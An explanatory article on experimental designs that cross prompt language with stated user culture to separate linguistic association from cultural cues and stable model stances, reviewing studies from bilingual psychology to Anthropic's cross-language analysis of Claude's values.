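# Experiments that cross prompt language with stated user culture to separate language effects from a model's own values

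## Why language and stated culture must be varied separately

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different advice about marriage, work and family depending on the language of the question. To find out why, researchers use factorial designs, which test combinations of two or more factors. In these experiments, they vary the language of the prompt and the country or culture it states, so that they can estimate the effect of each while the other stays fixed.

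A dilemma from *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) shows the difficulty. The eldest child of ageing parents has a career opportunity abroad. The younger siblings cannot manage alone, the extended family speaks of a duty to stay, and the parents say they will be fine but are plainly struggling. The prompt ends with "What should I do?", which in Hindi is "मुझे क्या करना चाहिए?" Suppose a model answers the English version with advice to take the job and send money home, and the Hindi version with advice to wait a year and settle the parents' care first.

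The two prompts differ both in language and in the evidence they give about who is asking, because most people who write in Hindi live in India. A human adviser who received the Hindi letter would guess that the writer lives there and might fit the advice to Indian family life. We therefore can't tell from the two answers alone whether the model has different values in Hindi, since either change could have made the difference.

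### Three explanations

The first possible explanation is linguistic association. A model learns from text, and Hindi text differs from English text in its writers, subjects and tone. A Hindi prompt would then draw out the patterns of Hindi writing regardless of who is asking, and those patterns may not match what Hindi speakers believe. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), a study of moral judgments across languages, found that the moral considerations that predict a model's verdict differ between languages and only partly match known cultural patterns. Language can also change answers in more mundane ways. Jeripity Venkata mentions that formal registers in languages like Hindi may be more deferential than casual English, and a scorer can mistake deferential advice for family-minded advice.

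If the prompt includes an explicit cultural cue such as "I am from India", the answer may follow it, and should do so as much in English as in Hindi. A Hindi prompt without that statement could then act as a weaker cue by hinting at the user's country.

A model may also have a stable stance and give much the same advice to everyone. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) gives an example from restaurant tipping. When the researchers specified a US context, the models suggested slightly higher tips, but all stayed well below the American standard of 20%. A Danish or Japanese context lowered the tips only slightly, even though tipping is rude in Japan. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now old, so the size of these shifts may be different in current systems.

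People sometimes call such a default the model's "character", which can be measured as the part of its answers that persists across languages and stated cultures. This takes at least two numbers, one for where the answers centre and one for how far they move. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's answers as a cloud of points in a space of human values. The cloud's radius measures how consistent the answers are, and an angle gives the direction its centre moves when the context changes. In that study, situational prompts moved the clouds systematically, whereas noise alone would only have spread them out. These measurements do not show whether a model believes anything.

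Any shift in a model's answers also needs to be compared with the shift that rewording a question produces. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave several models five rewordings of each task and computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 9.3% for a 40-item values questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. A gap between Hindi and English that is no larger than the gap between two English paraphrases is weak evidence of a cultural effect. The order of the options can also affect answers. In the tipping study's multiple-choice tasks, all six models chose substantially different options when the researchers reordered the list.

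### Four cells and the subtractions between them

The simplest design that separates the explanations has four cells, each a combination of factor values. Jeripity Venkata used this layout in early 2026 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" to half the conditions. The scores below are invented and rate advice from 1 (the family's needs decide) to 5 (the individual's wishes decide).

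| Invented scores | No country stated | "I am from India" |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Hindi prompt | 3.8 | 3.3 |

The language effect is the change in answers when only the prompt language changes. Subtracting down each of the table's two columns gives two language effects, one for each declared country. The stated-culture effect is the change in answers when only the declared country changes, found by subtracting along a row.

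| Contrast | Subtraction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language effect, no country stated | 3.8 − 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Language effect, India stated | 3.3 − 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Stated-culture effect, in English | 3.4 − 4.2 | −0.8 |
| Stated-culture effect, in Hindi | 3.3 − 3.8 | −0.5 |
| Interaction | −0.1 − (−0.4) | +0.3 |

The interaction is the difference between one factor's effects at the two values of the other factor. Calculating it from the rows also gives −0.5 − (−0.8) = +0.3. The two cues here are sub-additive, meaning that together they move the answer less than the sum of their separate effects. Hindi alone lowers the score by 0.4 and the statement alone lowers it by 0.8, a total of 1.2, but the Hindi prompt with the statement scores only 0.9 below the plain English prompt. Comparing only those two prompts would show the 0.9 drop but not how much of it came from the language, the statement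 or their interaction.

Each explanation, taken in its pure form, predicts its own pattern:

| Explanation | Language effect, no country stated | Language effect, country stated | Stated-culture effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic association | Present | Present, about the same size | Near zero |
| Explicit cultural cue | Near zero, unless the language hints at the country | Near zero | Present in both languages, smaller where the language already hints at the country |
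| Stable stance | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The middle column is the most informative. Once the prompt states that the user is Indian, the Hindi wording adds no information about the country, so any remaining language effect must have another source. In the invented scores, the effect of Hindi shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 when the country is stated. This suggests that most of the effect came from a guess about the user, although a scale with a floor can produce the same shrinkage, and interactions have other statistical problems. The remaining 0.1 isn't purely linguistic association either, because the choice between English and Hindi among Indians correlates with schooling and city life, so the language still carries information about the person.

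Adding a second country makes the test more informative. Hindi with India is a matched cell, because the language and stated country go together, while Hindi with Germany is mismatched. If linguistic association drives the answers, a stated German who writes in Hindi should get advice close to what other Hindi prompts get, but if the stated country drives them, that user should get the advice Germans get in any language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) uses English and simplified Chinese prompts, each combined with an American cultural prompt, a Chinese one or none, which gives two matched cells, two mismatched cells and two with no stated culture. Mismatched cells are somewhat artificial, since few real users resemble them, but the explanations' predictions differ most there.

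A model can have a stable stance even if language and country both affect its answers. All four invented scores are above the midpoint of 3, so this imaginary model leans towards the individual's wishes in every cell. Its average is about 3.7, though that would change if the experimenter added more countries. Real models may well show a mixture of a stable stance, language effects and country effects, in which case researchers should estimate how much each contributes. They would also need data on what people in India think to judge whether 3.7 is high for advice to an Indian user.

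### The surveys that supply the human benchmark

Much of this research concerns individualism versus collectivism. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* defines individualism as the extent to which people feel independent rather than interdependent as members of larger wholes. It means that others expect a person to make individual choices and decisions, not that the person is egoistic. In the dilemma of the eldest child, an individualist answer starts from the career and a collectivist one from the parents. According to the same page, the country scores do not mean much as numbers, and the worldwide pattern is what matters.

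Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* presents his questionnaire, the VSM, as a tool for comparing groups. It has 24 questions with five-point answers, which simple formulas convert into country-level scores on six dimensions, including individualism. In Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), respondents first imagine an ideal job and rate how important various features of it would be.

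Some of the 24 questions suit a chatbot badly. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which put the whole module to ten models, cites those about the respondent's health and how often they feel nervous or tense. It also points out that the formula for each dimension contains an unreported constant, so absolute scores are not comparable. A factorial design can still measure a language effect, because the constant cancels when one cell is subtracted from another. A claim that a model scores "like Germany" is weaker because it relies on absolute scores.

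Translation is a bigger problem when measuring the language effect. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* questionnaire is available in many languages, but other researchers contributed these versions, which were published without quality control. If one version words an item more strongly than another, a model's scores may differ between the languages for that reason alone.

The other common benchmark is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. Its interviewers give a standardised questionnaire to representative national samples, on subjects including family, religion, work, politics and gender equality. Recent studies of language models use the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. It covered 64 countries and societies and had more than 80,000 respondents, according to the IHSN survey catalogue.

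Researchers can use such data to compute alignment with survey data, which is how close a model's answers are to those of human respondents in a given country. This differs from the effects in the table. A sentence about India can move a model's answers a long way without bringing them closer to Indian respondents' answers, because the shift may overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

### Bilingual people as a precedent

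Psychologists had the same problem with human subjects. Cross-cultural studies usually test each group in its native language, so a difference between Americans and Chinese may come from the culture or from the language of the test. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) tested bilinguals to separate the two effects, and believed they were the first to attempt this in research on cognition.

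Participants saw three words, such as monkey, panda and bananas, and chose the two that were most closely related. Pairing monkey with panda counted as categorical, since both are animals, and pairing monkey with bananas counted as relational, since monkeys eat bananas. The score was the number of relational pairs minus the number of categorical pairs over ten test items. The first study had 43 European Americans, 119 Chinese students in Beijing, and 131 students at the University of Michigan who came from Mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong or Singapore. The Americans took the test in English, and the researchers randomly assigned the Chinese students to take it in English or Chinese.

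Culture mattered even when language was held constant. Among students tested in English in the United States, both Chinese groups sorted more by relationship than the Americans, who clearly preferred categories. Language also affected the mainland Chinese students, who sorted less by relationship in English than in Chinese. In Beijing, their average score was 3.24 in Chinese and 1.63 in English. The difference was larger among mainland students at Michigan, who averaged 4.64 in Chinese and slightly below zero in English. Ji and colleagues suggest that living in America had made language a stronger cue for them. Students from Hong Kong and Singapore showed no significant language effect.

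That last result counts against the idea that Chinese or English grammar forces a way of sorting, because these students read the same two languages. The researchers favor an explanation based on how the students learned English. Children in Hong Kong typically begin English at about three and use it daily, whereas Mainland students learn it later and mostly in class, so each language may stay tied to its own associations for Mainland students. English test scores did not predict the groupings, so proficiency is an unlikely cause.

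The difference between the Chinese groups is an interaction, and it was not statistically significant in the first study. A second study found a significant interaction (p < .002) among 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing, who each took the test in both languages about two weeks apart. The new samples also addressed the concern that the students in the first study who had gone to America were unusual, or that one group contained more graduate students than the other.

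The researchers could not find enough Americans who read and wrote Chinese, so no Americans took the test in Chinese. That combination is easy to test with a language model. The experimenter writes the prompt in Chinese, adds "I am from the United States", and can run the same model through every other combination on the same afternoon, with no differences in age, schooling or migration between the groups.

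Culture means something different when an experimenter can set it by adding a sentence to a prompt. For a student in Beijing, it was a whole upbringing that no experimenter could assign. A closer human parallel is the kind of experiment described in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, in which researchers showed people in Hong Kong symbols of Chinese or Western culture to see whether their behaviour and attitudes would shift to match. Even then, the symbols activate cultural knowledge that the person has already internalised. And in Ji's study the culture belonged to the person who sorted the words, whereas "I am from India" describes the user who asks for advice. A model that changes its answer after reading that sentence may be adapting to the user, as a good adviser would, rather than answering as an Indian or predicting what Indians would say.

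## Chinese and English prompts with no stated culture

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* by Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) is closely comparable to the experiments on bilingual students. They gave two language models the same psychological tests in Chinese and in English, with nothing in the prompt about who was asking. The models, both now old, were OpenAI's GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) and ERNIE 3.5 (ERNIE-3.5-8K-0205) from the Chinese company Baidu.

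The tests covered two ideas from cultural psychology, social orientation and cognitive style. Social orientation ranges from independent to interdependent and is close to Hofstede's contrast between individualism and collectivism. Cognitive style is a person's habitual way of processing information. Analytic thinkers concentrate on an object and its own traits, while holistic thinkers pay more attention to the context. Psychologists associate independent orientation and analytic thinking with Western countries, and interdependent orientation and holistic thinking with East Asia.

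Four tasks measured social orientation. Three were questionnaires about collectivism, and in the fourth the model chose the picture of paired circles that best showed how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. Three other tasks measured cognitive style. In the first, the model read short stories about someone's behaviour and rated how much personality or circumstances had caused it. The second used logical arguments that are valid but absurd, such as one concluding that cigarettes are healthy because they come from plants. In the third, the model rated how likely certain changes were, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults.

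Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the researchers ran each measure 100 times in each language and reset the model between runs. In Chinese, both models chose circles that overlapped more and gave more collectivist answers. They also put more weight on circumstances, rejected more of the valid but absurd arguments, and rated change as more likely. As a practical test, the researchers asked for the best slogan for products such as insurance. Requests in Chinese more often produced a slogan about protecting the family, while requests in English more often produced one about personal peace of mind.

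Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Those standards are usually based on Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The standard deviation in a human study reflects how much people differ from one another, but here it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it repeats the same test. That variation may be very small, so a small shift can produce a large d. Running the test a hundred times also doesn't make up for its short length, because each run repeats the same few questions.

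### The missing cells

Lu and colleagues also ran the tests in English with an added sentence: "You are an average person born and living in China." The answers became more interdependent and holistic, and closely resembled those that Chinese prompts had produced. This gives the study three cells of the basic design:

| | No country stated | China stated | United States stated |
|---|---|---|---|
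| English prompt | Tested | Tested | Missing |
| Chinese prompt | Tested | Missing | Missing |

These cells are enough to calculate the effect of language when no country is stated and the effect of stated culture in English. Calculating the interaction also requires the Chinese prompt with the sentence about China, which would show whether using Chinese changes the answers further once the prompt has named a Chinese person. Answers to the Chinese prompt closely resemble answers to the English prompt with the added sentence, but this doesn't settle the question because two different causes can move a score by the same amount.

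The added sentence is also a persona instruction, which tells the model whom to play, rather than a statement about the user.

### A replication with more models and items

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with four to twelve items per task, and had not released their test items or prompts. Without these, exact replication is impossible, and it is hard to check whether the models had memorised published scales. A further objection to the tests is that a collectivism questionnaire assumes a respondent with a self, whereas a model has learned to continue text.

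They also argue that a tendency is not intrinsic if one sentence can reverse it. That seems too strong, because an instruction can override even a consistent default. Lu and colleagues' claim is modest in any case. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the models do not possess culture as humans do, and that the tendencies probably reflect patterns in training text.

Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 new items per experiment in each language, based on the scales that the original study cites. They tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, and asked each model to justify its ratings. In the table, a positive difference means a higher score in Chinese.

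| Experiment | Average language difference | p | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a situation improves (0 to 1) | 0.005 | 0.15 | DeepSeek +0.025, Qwen +0.015 |
| Causes of behaviour (1 to 7) | 0.023 | 0.24 | Qwen +0.567, GPT −0.183, ERNIE −0.175 |
| Logical arguments (yes or no) | 0.000 | 1.00 | None |
| Future of a relationship (1 to 7) | −0.004 | 0.92 | Kimi −0.30, GPT +0.23 |

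The average language differences are tiny. Adding a sentence saying that people grow and change raised the first experiment's scores by 0.165, about thirty times the language difference. In a small extra test with the paired circles, only ERNIE's answers changed with the language.

Opposite effects can cancel out in an average over eight models, though. Of the 32 comparisons (eight models in four experiments), seven were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Results were higher in Chinese in four of the seven and lower in three, and four of the seven came from GPT and Qwen. So language probably affected some models on some tasks, but not in the consistent cultural direction that Lu and colleagues had reported.

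Several features of the replication make a null result more likely. Its instructions told models not to assume unstated details, such as cultural background, and to give the neutral rating of 4 when a scenario lacked evidence. This could remove the original effect if it came from guesses about the user. In the first experiment, which replaces three collectivism questionnaires, models judge how likely a situation is to improve. A sample item about two people in a quarrel seems closer to the original task on change than to collectivism. The logic experiment is hard to interpret because its stated design uses arguments that fit or contradict collectivist values, while the reported results compare factual with reasoning tasks.

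The experiment on the causes of behaviour has a different problem. Its prompts told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, so it does not measure the effect of language without a stated culture. It does add the condition missing from the original study, Chinese prompts with a stated Chinese culture. If Chinese prompts work mainly as a hint about nationality, stating the nationality in both languages should leave only a small difference between them. Such a result does not contradict what Lu and colleagues found when they stated no country. Even with the same persona, Qwen scored 0.567 points higher in Chinese (d = 0.54), so the hint cannot fully explain that model's difference between languages.

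Sun and Wang sent their criticisms to *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original paper. The journal declined them, saying that the criticisms neither clarified the study further nor challenged its conclusions enough. Lu and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly. In their published comments to Dolan in January 2026, Zhang and Lu do not mention the critique, but they warn against generalising to other models or other versions of the same models.

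### Crossing the language with the model's country of origin

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) crossed prompt language with the model's country of origin. GPT-4o represented the United States and ERNIE 4.5 represented China, with DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 for drawing tasks. Each model did eight tasks in Chinese and in English, 100 times per language. Other language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, scored the pictures and open-ended answers.

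The tasks came from studies that found differences between East Asians and North Americans. East Asians tend to put more objects into a drawing and mention more of a scene's background. Americans tend to place more value on feeling excited, and Chinese people on feeling calm. The table shows the main differences between Chinese and English prompts, averaged over the American and Chinese models.

| Measure | Chinese prompts | English prompts | Cohen's d | Compared with people |
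|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in a drawn landscape | 10.71 | 8.91 | 0.49 | Same direction |
| Objects in a description of a scene | 10.06 | 10.90 | 0.36 | Reversed |
| Blame on the individual | 4.68 | 4.74 | 0.23 | Same direction |
| Blame on the group or situation | 3.05 | 2.93 | 0.34 | Same direction |
| Grouping words by relationship | 7.10 | 7.04 | 0.03 | No difference |
| Wish for excited feelings | 4.12 | 4.52 | 0.93 | Same direction |
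| Wish for calm feelings | 4.72 | 4.93 | 0.92 | Reversed |

In the last row, d is misleading because a gap of only 0.21 on a five-point scale counts as a large effect when a chatbot's answers vary so little between runs. In English, ERNIE gave calm feelings the highest possible rating in every run. English prompts increased the wish to feel calm as well as the wish to feel excited, so they did not bring out the American preference for excitement over calm. Hu and colleagues call this an intensity bias. They suggest a similar explanation for the scene descriptions, that English prompts simply elicit more detailed prose.

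They attribute the high ratings to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model using people's judgments of its answers. They think this training produces a cheerful "service persona" that masks cultural differences. The explanation is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after RLHF.

Ji, Zhang and Nisbett gave the same word-grouping task to bilingual students, and those from mainland China chose relationships more often in Chinese than in English. Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that language also affected both models, by roughly a point and a half each. ERNIE, the Chinese model, scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. The two models averaged 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, so GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 and 7.3. GPT-4o therefore shifted in the same direction as the students, while ERNIE shifted in the opposite direction.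 Hu and colleagues conclude from the near-identical averages that language had no such effect on the models, but the averages are close because the two shifts nearly cancel out.

The models switched patterns on the attribution task, which asked why an employee kept turning up late. ERNIE blamed the individual less in Chinese than in English, as human research predicts, while GPT-4o's ratings on that measure did not change significantly. The interaction between model and language was significant (F(1,396) = 18.21, p < .001). Prompt language alone therefore cannot explain the results on both tasks.

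Hu and colleagues conclude that models neither inherit their developers' culture nor switch cultures with the language as bilinguals do. They propose the term "machine culture" for regularities that arise from training and have no close human equivalent. The reversals support the claim that models do neither, but the evidence about developers is weaker because one American and one Chinese system differ in much more than their country of origin. The prompts stated no nationality, so the study again covers only the condition without a stated country, this time with newer models.

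### Training text and answers about China

None of these experiments traced a language effect to its source, but Waight, Yang and colleagues did so for one subject, the Chinese government, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that follow government scripts and about 199,000 items from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then looked for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

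About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, about 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of this wording reached the collection through other websites.

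AI companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorised text. They gave the models the first ten words of phrases typical of the state material. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the general Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. They trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages, then gave all copies the same English training in answering questions. When asked in Chinese, the copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably about China's government than the original model in almost 80%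 of comparisons. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. Asked in Chinese "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

This is the best evidence so far for linguistic association, because the researchers changed the training text and kept the questions the same. Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages, with the largest effects in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with simplified Chinese. A guess about the user would not produce that order, because someone who writes in Japanese is not especially likely to admire the Chinese government.

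The experiment differs from the training of a commercial model because Llama was trained on the Chinese articles last, and later documents probably have more influence than earlier ones. The researchers therefore checked whether commercial models show the predicted behaviour. In November 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, translated into a common language, without knowing which prompt language had produced each one. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so Chinese prompts did not simply make every answer more positive.

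In further tests between March and May 2024, a language model judged the answers. It chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Results were similar for questions from real users.

A model might still favour China in Chinese because it treats the language as a sign that the reader is Chinese and adjusts its answers to please them. Waight and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest form of this idea. In early 2025, they ran tests for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more than English answers did. In countries with the most press freedom, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. If models were only flattering the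 reader's country, the effect should be as strong in Norwegian as in Turkmen. The pattern is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the rest in many other ways. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5, in 38 countries.

Other studies have found the same shift towards China when prompts are in Chinese. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all eleven models, including those built outside China, were more pro-China in Mandarin on a measure that corrects for a general tendency to agree. The researchers call this an association because they did not manipulate training data. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which covers models that also process images, reports state-aligned framing in 15.98% of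 answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Refusals were slightly rarer in Chinese, so the difference came from how the models described events.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) disputes how much of this comes from pretraining text. It compares seven model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and concludes that geopolitical bias originates in that stage. After post-training, five of the seven shifted towards China when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, and two shifted away, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.45). Before post-training, all seven shifted towards China, mostly by small amounts. This is compatible with Chinese pretraining text having an influence that post-training can strengthen, weaken or reverse. Mistral's shift towards China grew from 0.60 to 2.64 after post-training,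 while Qwen's reversed from 0.13 to −0.99.

Linguistic association may also be unusually strong for political questions about China. Governments publish large amounts of text with consistent phrasing, and critical replies in the same language may be scarce. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. Writing about ageing parents or career choices has no comparable central source. Chinese text may well contain more appeals to family duty than English text, but Waight and colleagues did not test whether such text changes a model's personal advice.

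### What a language-only contrast cannot decide

The answer to a question like "Is China an autocracy?" should not depend on who is asking, but advice may. When Lu and colleagues asked for an insurance slogan in Chinese, the language of the prompt was itself good evidence that the customers would be Chinese. Comparing languages therefore cannot show whether the model adapted the slogan to that market or reproduced a pattern it learned from Chinese advertising.

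To separate the effect of the prompt's language from that of the market, the experimenter has to state the market, for example by asking in Chinese for a campaign in Chicago and in English for one in Shanghai. More runs, items or models would not separate them. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* does the equivalent for surveys.

Finding no difference between Chinese and English prompts does not show that a model's stance is stable, because the model may still change its advice when a user mentions living in Shanghai.

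## Claude's conversations in twenty languages

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the prompts and chose their language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) examines how the company's chatbot, Claude, answered real users who chose their own language. The sample covers three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the twenty most common languages on Claude.ai, with 309,815 conversations in total, or about 5,000 for each model-language pair. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

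Every conversation involved a subjective task, one where Claude had to weigh tradeoffs or make a judgment. Sampling equally from each pair of language and model matters because speakers of different languages may prefer different models. If English speakers used Opus 4.7 more than Hindi speakers did, a plain average would make that model's habits look like an effect of English.

### How the researchers measured values

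Huang (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values in Claude's replies across 700,000 conversations. For the new study, the researchers merged values with similar meanings by hand, which left 339. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mark each of these as present or absent in every conversation, and to label the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. A "value" here is a feature of the text, such as encouragement or accuracy. The Decoder notes that Anthropic does not claim Claude holds these values as an agent.

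The researchers then applied dimensionality reduction, which finds labels that tend to occur together and replaces them with a few scores. Replies that the tool labelled as warm, for example, were often encouraging and positive too, and less often rigorous or accurate. An axis from warmth to rigor captures this pattern, and each conversation has a position on it. The study uses four such axes:

| Axis | Typical values at the first end | Typical values at the second end |
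|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–Rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–Brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor–Execution | Intellectual honesty, humility | Results orientation, optimization |

The axis names are simplifications. Transparency counts towards both rigor and candor, and accommodation counts towards both deference and brevity. The two ends of an axis are also not always opposites. According to The Decoder, warmer replies tended to be less rigorous, but depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

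Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the statistical controls. This figure measures how well four scores summarise 339 labels, not how much of the variation language or model explains. If the labels were unrelated and equally variable, any four of them would capture about 1.2%. The axes therefore reflect real groupings, though they leave out most of the variation between conversations.

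None of the axes measures individualism against collectivism, a contrast used in much of the other research on language and culture. They mostly describe how Claude helps someone. Advice to stay near ageing parents can be warm or rigorous, and so can advice to take a job abroad. Claude could therefore have the same position on all four axes in two languages while recommending different choices in each.

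The analysis controlled for task, topic and the user's expressed values, which brought it closer to comparing similar requests in different languages. Without these controls, Claude might look warmer in one language because its speakers more often asked for comfort, or more rigorous in another because its speakers more often wanted a report checked.

### Differences between the models

The researchers averaged the positions of each model's conversations and expressed the result in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample.

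| Model | Deference–Caution | Warmth–Rigor | Depth–Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Deference, 0.14 | Warmth, 0.17 | Brevity, 0.14 |
| Opus 4.6 | Deference, 0.09 | Rigor, 0.10 | Brevity, 0.08 |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution, 0.24 | Rigor | Depth, 0.23 |

On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leaned towards candor and Opus 4.6 towards execution. Sonnet 4.6 often affirmed users' ideas, joked with them and offered comfort without judging. Opus 4.7 warned about risks users hadn't asked about, challenged false assumptions and admitted its own errors. Opus 4.6 got straight to the point and kept to what the user had requested.

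These differences are small. The largest, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the first axis, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. With over 100,000 conversations per model, even much smaller gaps would be statistically detectable.

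These numbers can't be compared directly with the effects of about 0.9 that Hu and colleagues found between repeated runs of the same test in Chinese and English. Anthropic's standard deviation reflects how much conversations differ across all kinds of users and requests, so the same change in Claude's behaviour would produce a smaller number.

Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most towards rigor, but the results seem to put it slightly behind Opus 4.6. The sample draws equally on the three models, so their positions on an axis should average roughly zero, as they do on the other two axes in the table. On Warmth–Rigor, this would put Opus 4.7 at about 0.07 towards rigor. The description may be based on the individual values on which the models differ most, such as candid critiques of users' work, rather than on the average position.

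### Character and character training

Anthropic thinks the differences between models probably come partly from character training, the part of fine-tuning that shapes a model's traits and manner. This training differed slightly between models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it intends and warns that Claude might not always live up to them.

The models also differ in many other fine-tuning decisions, and the study doesn't isolate any of them. Isolating the effect of character training would require copies of one model that differ only in that training. Anthropic suggests that researchers try a similar test in future by adjusting the character training, or the standing instructions Claude receives before a conversation, and checking whether its positions on the axes move as expected.

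Anthropic also points out that the profiles match the impressions of users and its own staff. Users commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and the launch announcement for Sonnet 4.6 called it warm. This suggests that the labels reflect something people notice. But The Decoder objects that agreement with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check, and the labeller, Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three models being studied. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because the conversations are private. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot partnership with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which may make outside checks easier.

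The study uses "character" in a narrower sense than a stable stance. It measures every position as a distance from the average of three Claude models, so any tendency they all share doesn't show up. If all three were far warmer than every other company's models, the table above would be the same.

An average over twenty languages could also hide the fact that a model is cautious in English and deferential in Arabic. Comparing the grid's sixty cells can test for this. Opus 4.7's relative caution would be stable if it were the most cautious of the three models in all twenty languages. If the order changed from language to language, that would be an interaction between model and language, like the one Hu and colleagues found for GPT-4o and ERNIE.

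### Differences between the languages

Claude's values varied most between languages on Warmth–Rigor and Candor–Execution, and least on the other two axes. These languages were at the extremes:

| Axis | First end | Second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–Caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–Rigor | Hindi and Arabic | English and Russian |
| Depth–Brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor–Execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

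In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite phrasing and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

The labeller might have caused some of this by reading ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth. Jeripity Venkata raised a similar concern about deferential registers in his study of personal dilemmas. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for such bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages. Translation leaves the content much the same, so large changes in the labels would suggest labeller bias. Anthropic also reviewed labels by hand, but it does not rule out some remaining bias.

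### Who writes in each language

These users chose their own language, and the analysis did not include their nationality. People who write to Claude in Hindi and people who write in Russian may differ in age, profession, experience with chatbots and what they hope to hear. A researcher who translates one prompt into two languages avoids this problem, because the same person has written both versions.

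Controlling for task, topic and user values reduces the problem, but only for differences that the labels capture. Two users can ask for feedback on similar plans and express the same values while one writes formally and the other jokes. Sonnet 4.6 tends to mirror a user's tone and formality, so some of the warmth in Hindi may come from the users' own style. Controlling for user values could also hide part of a real language effect. If Claude is warm in Hindi and the user responds warmly, the tool may label the user as warm too, and the control then removes some of the difference that Claude caused.

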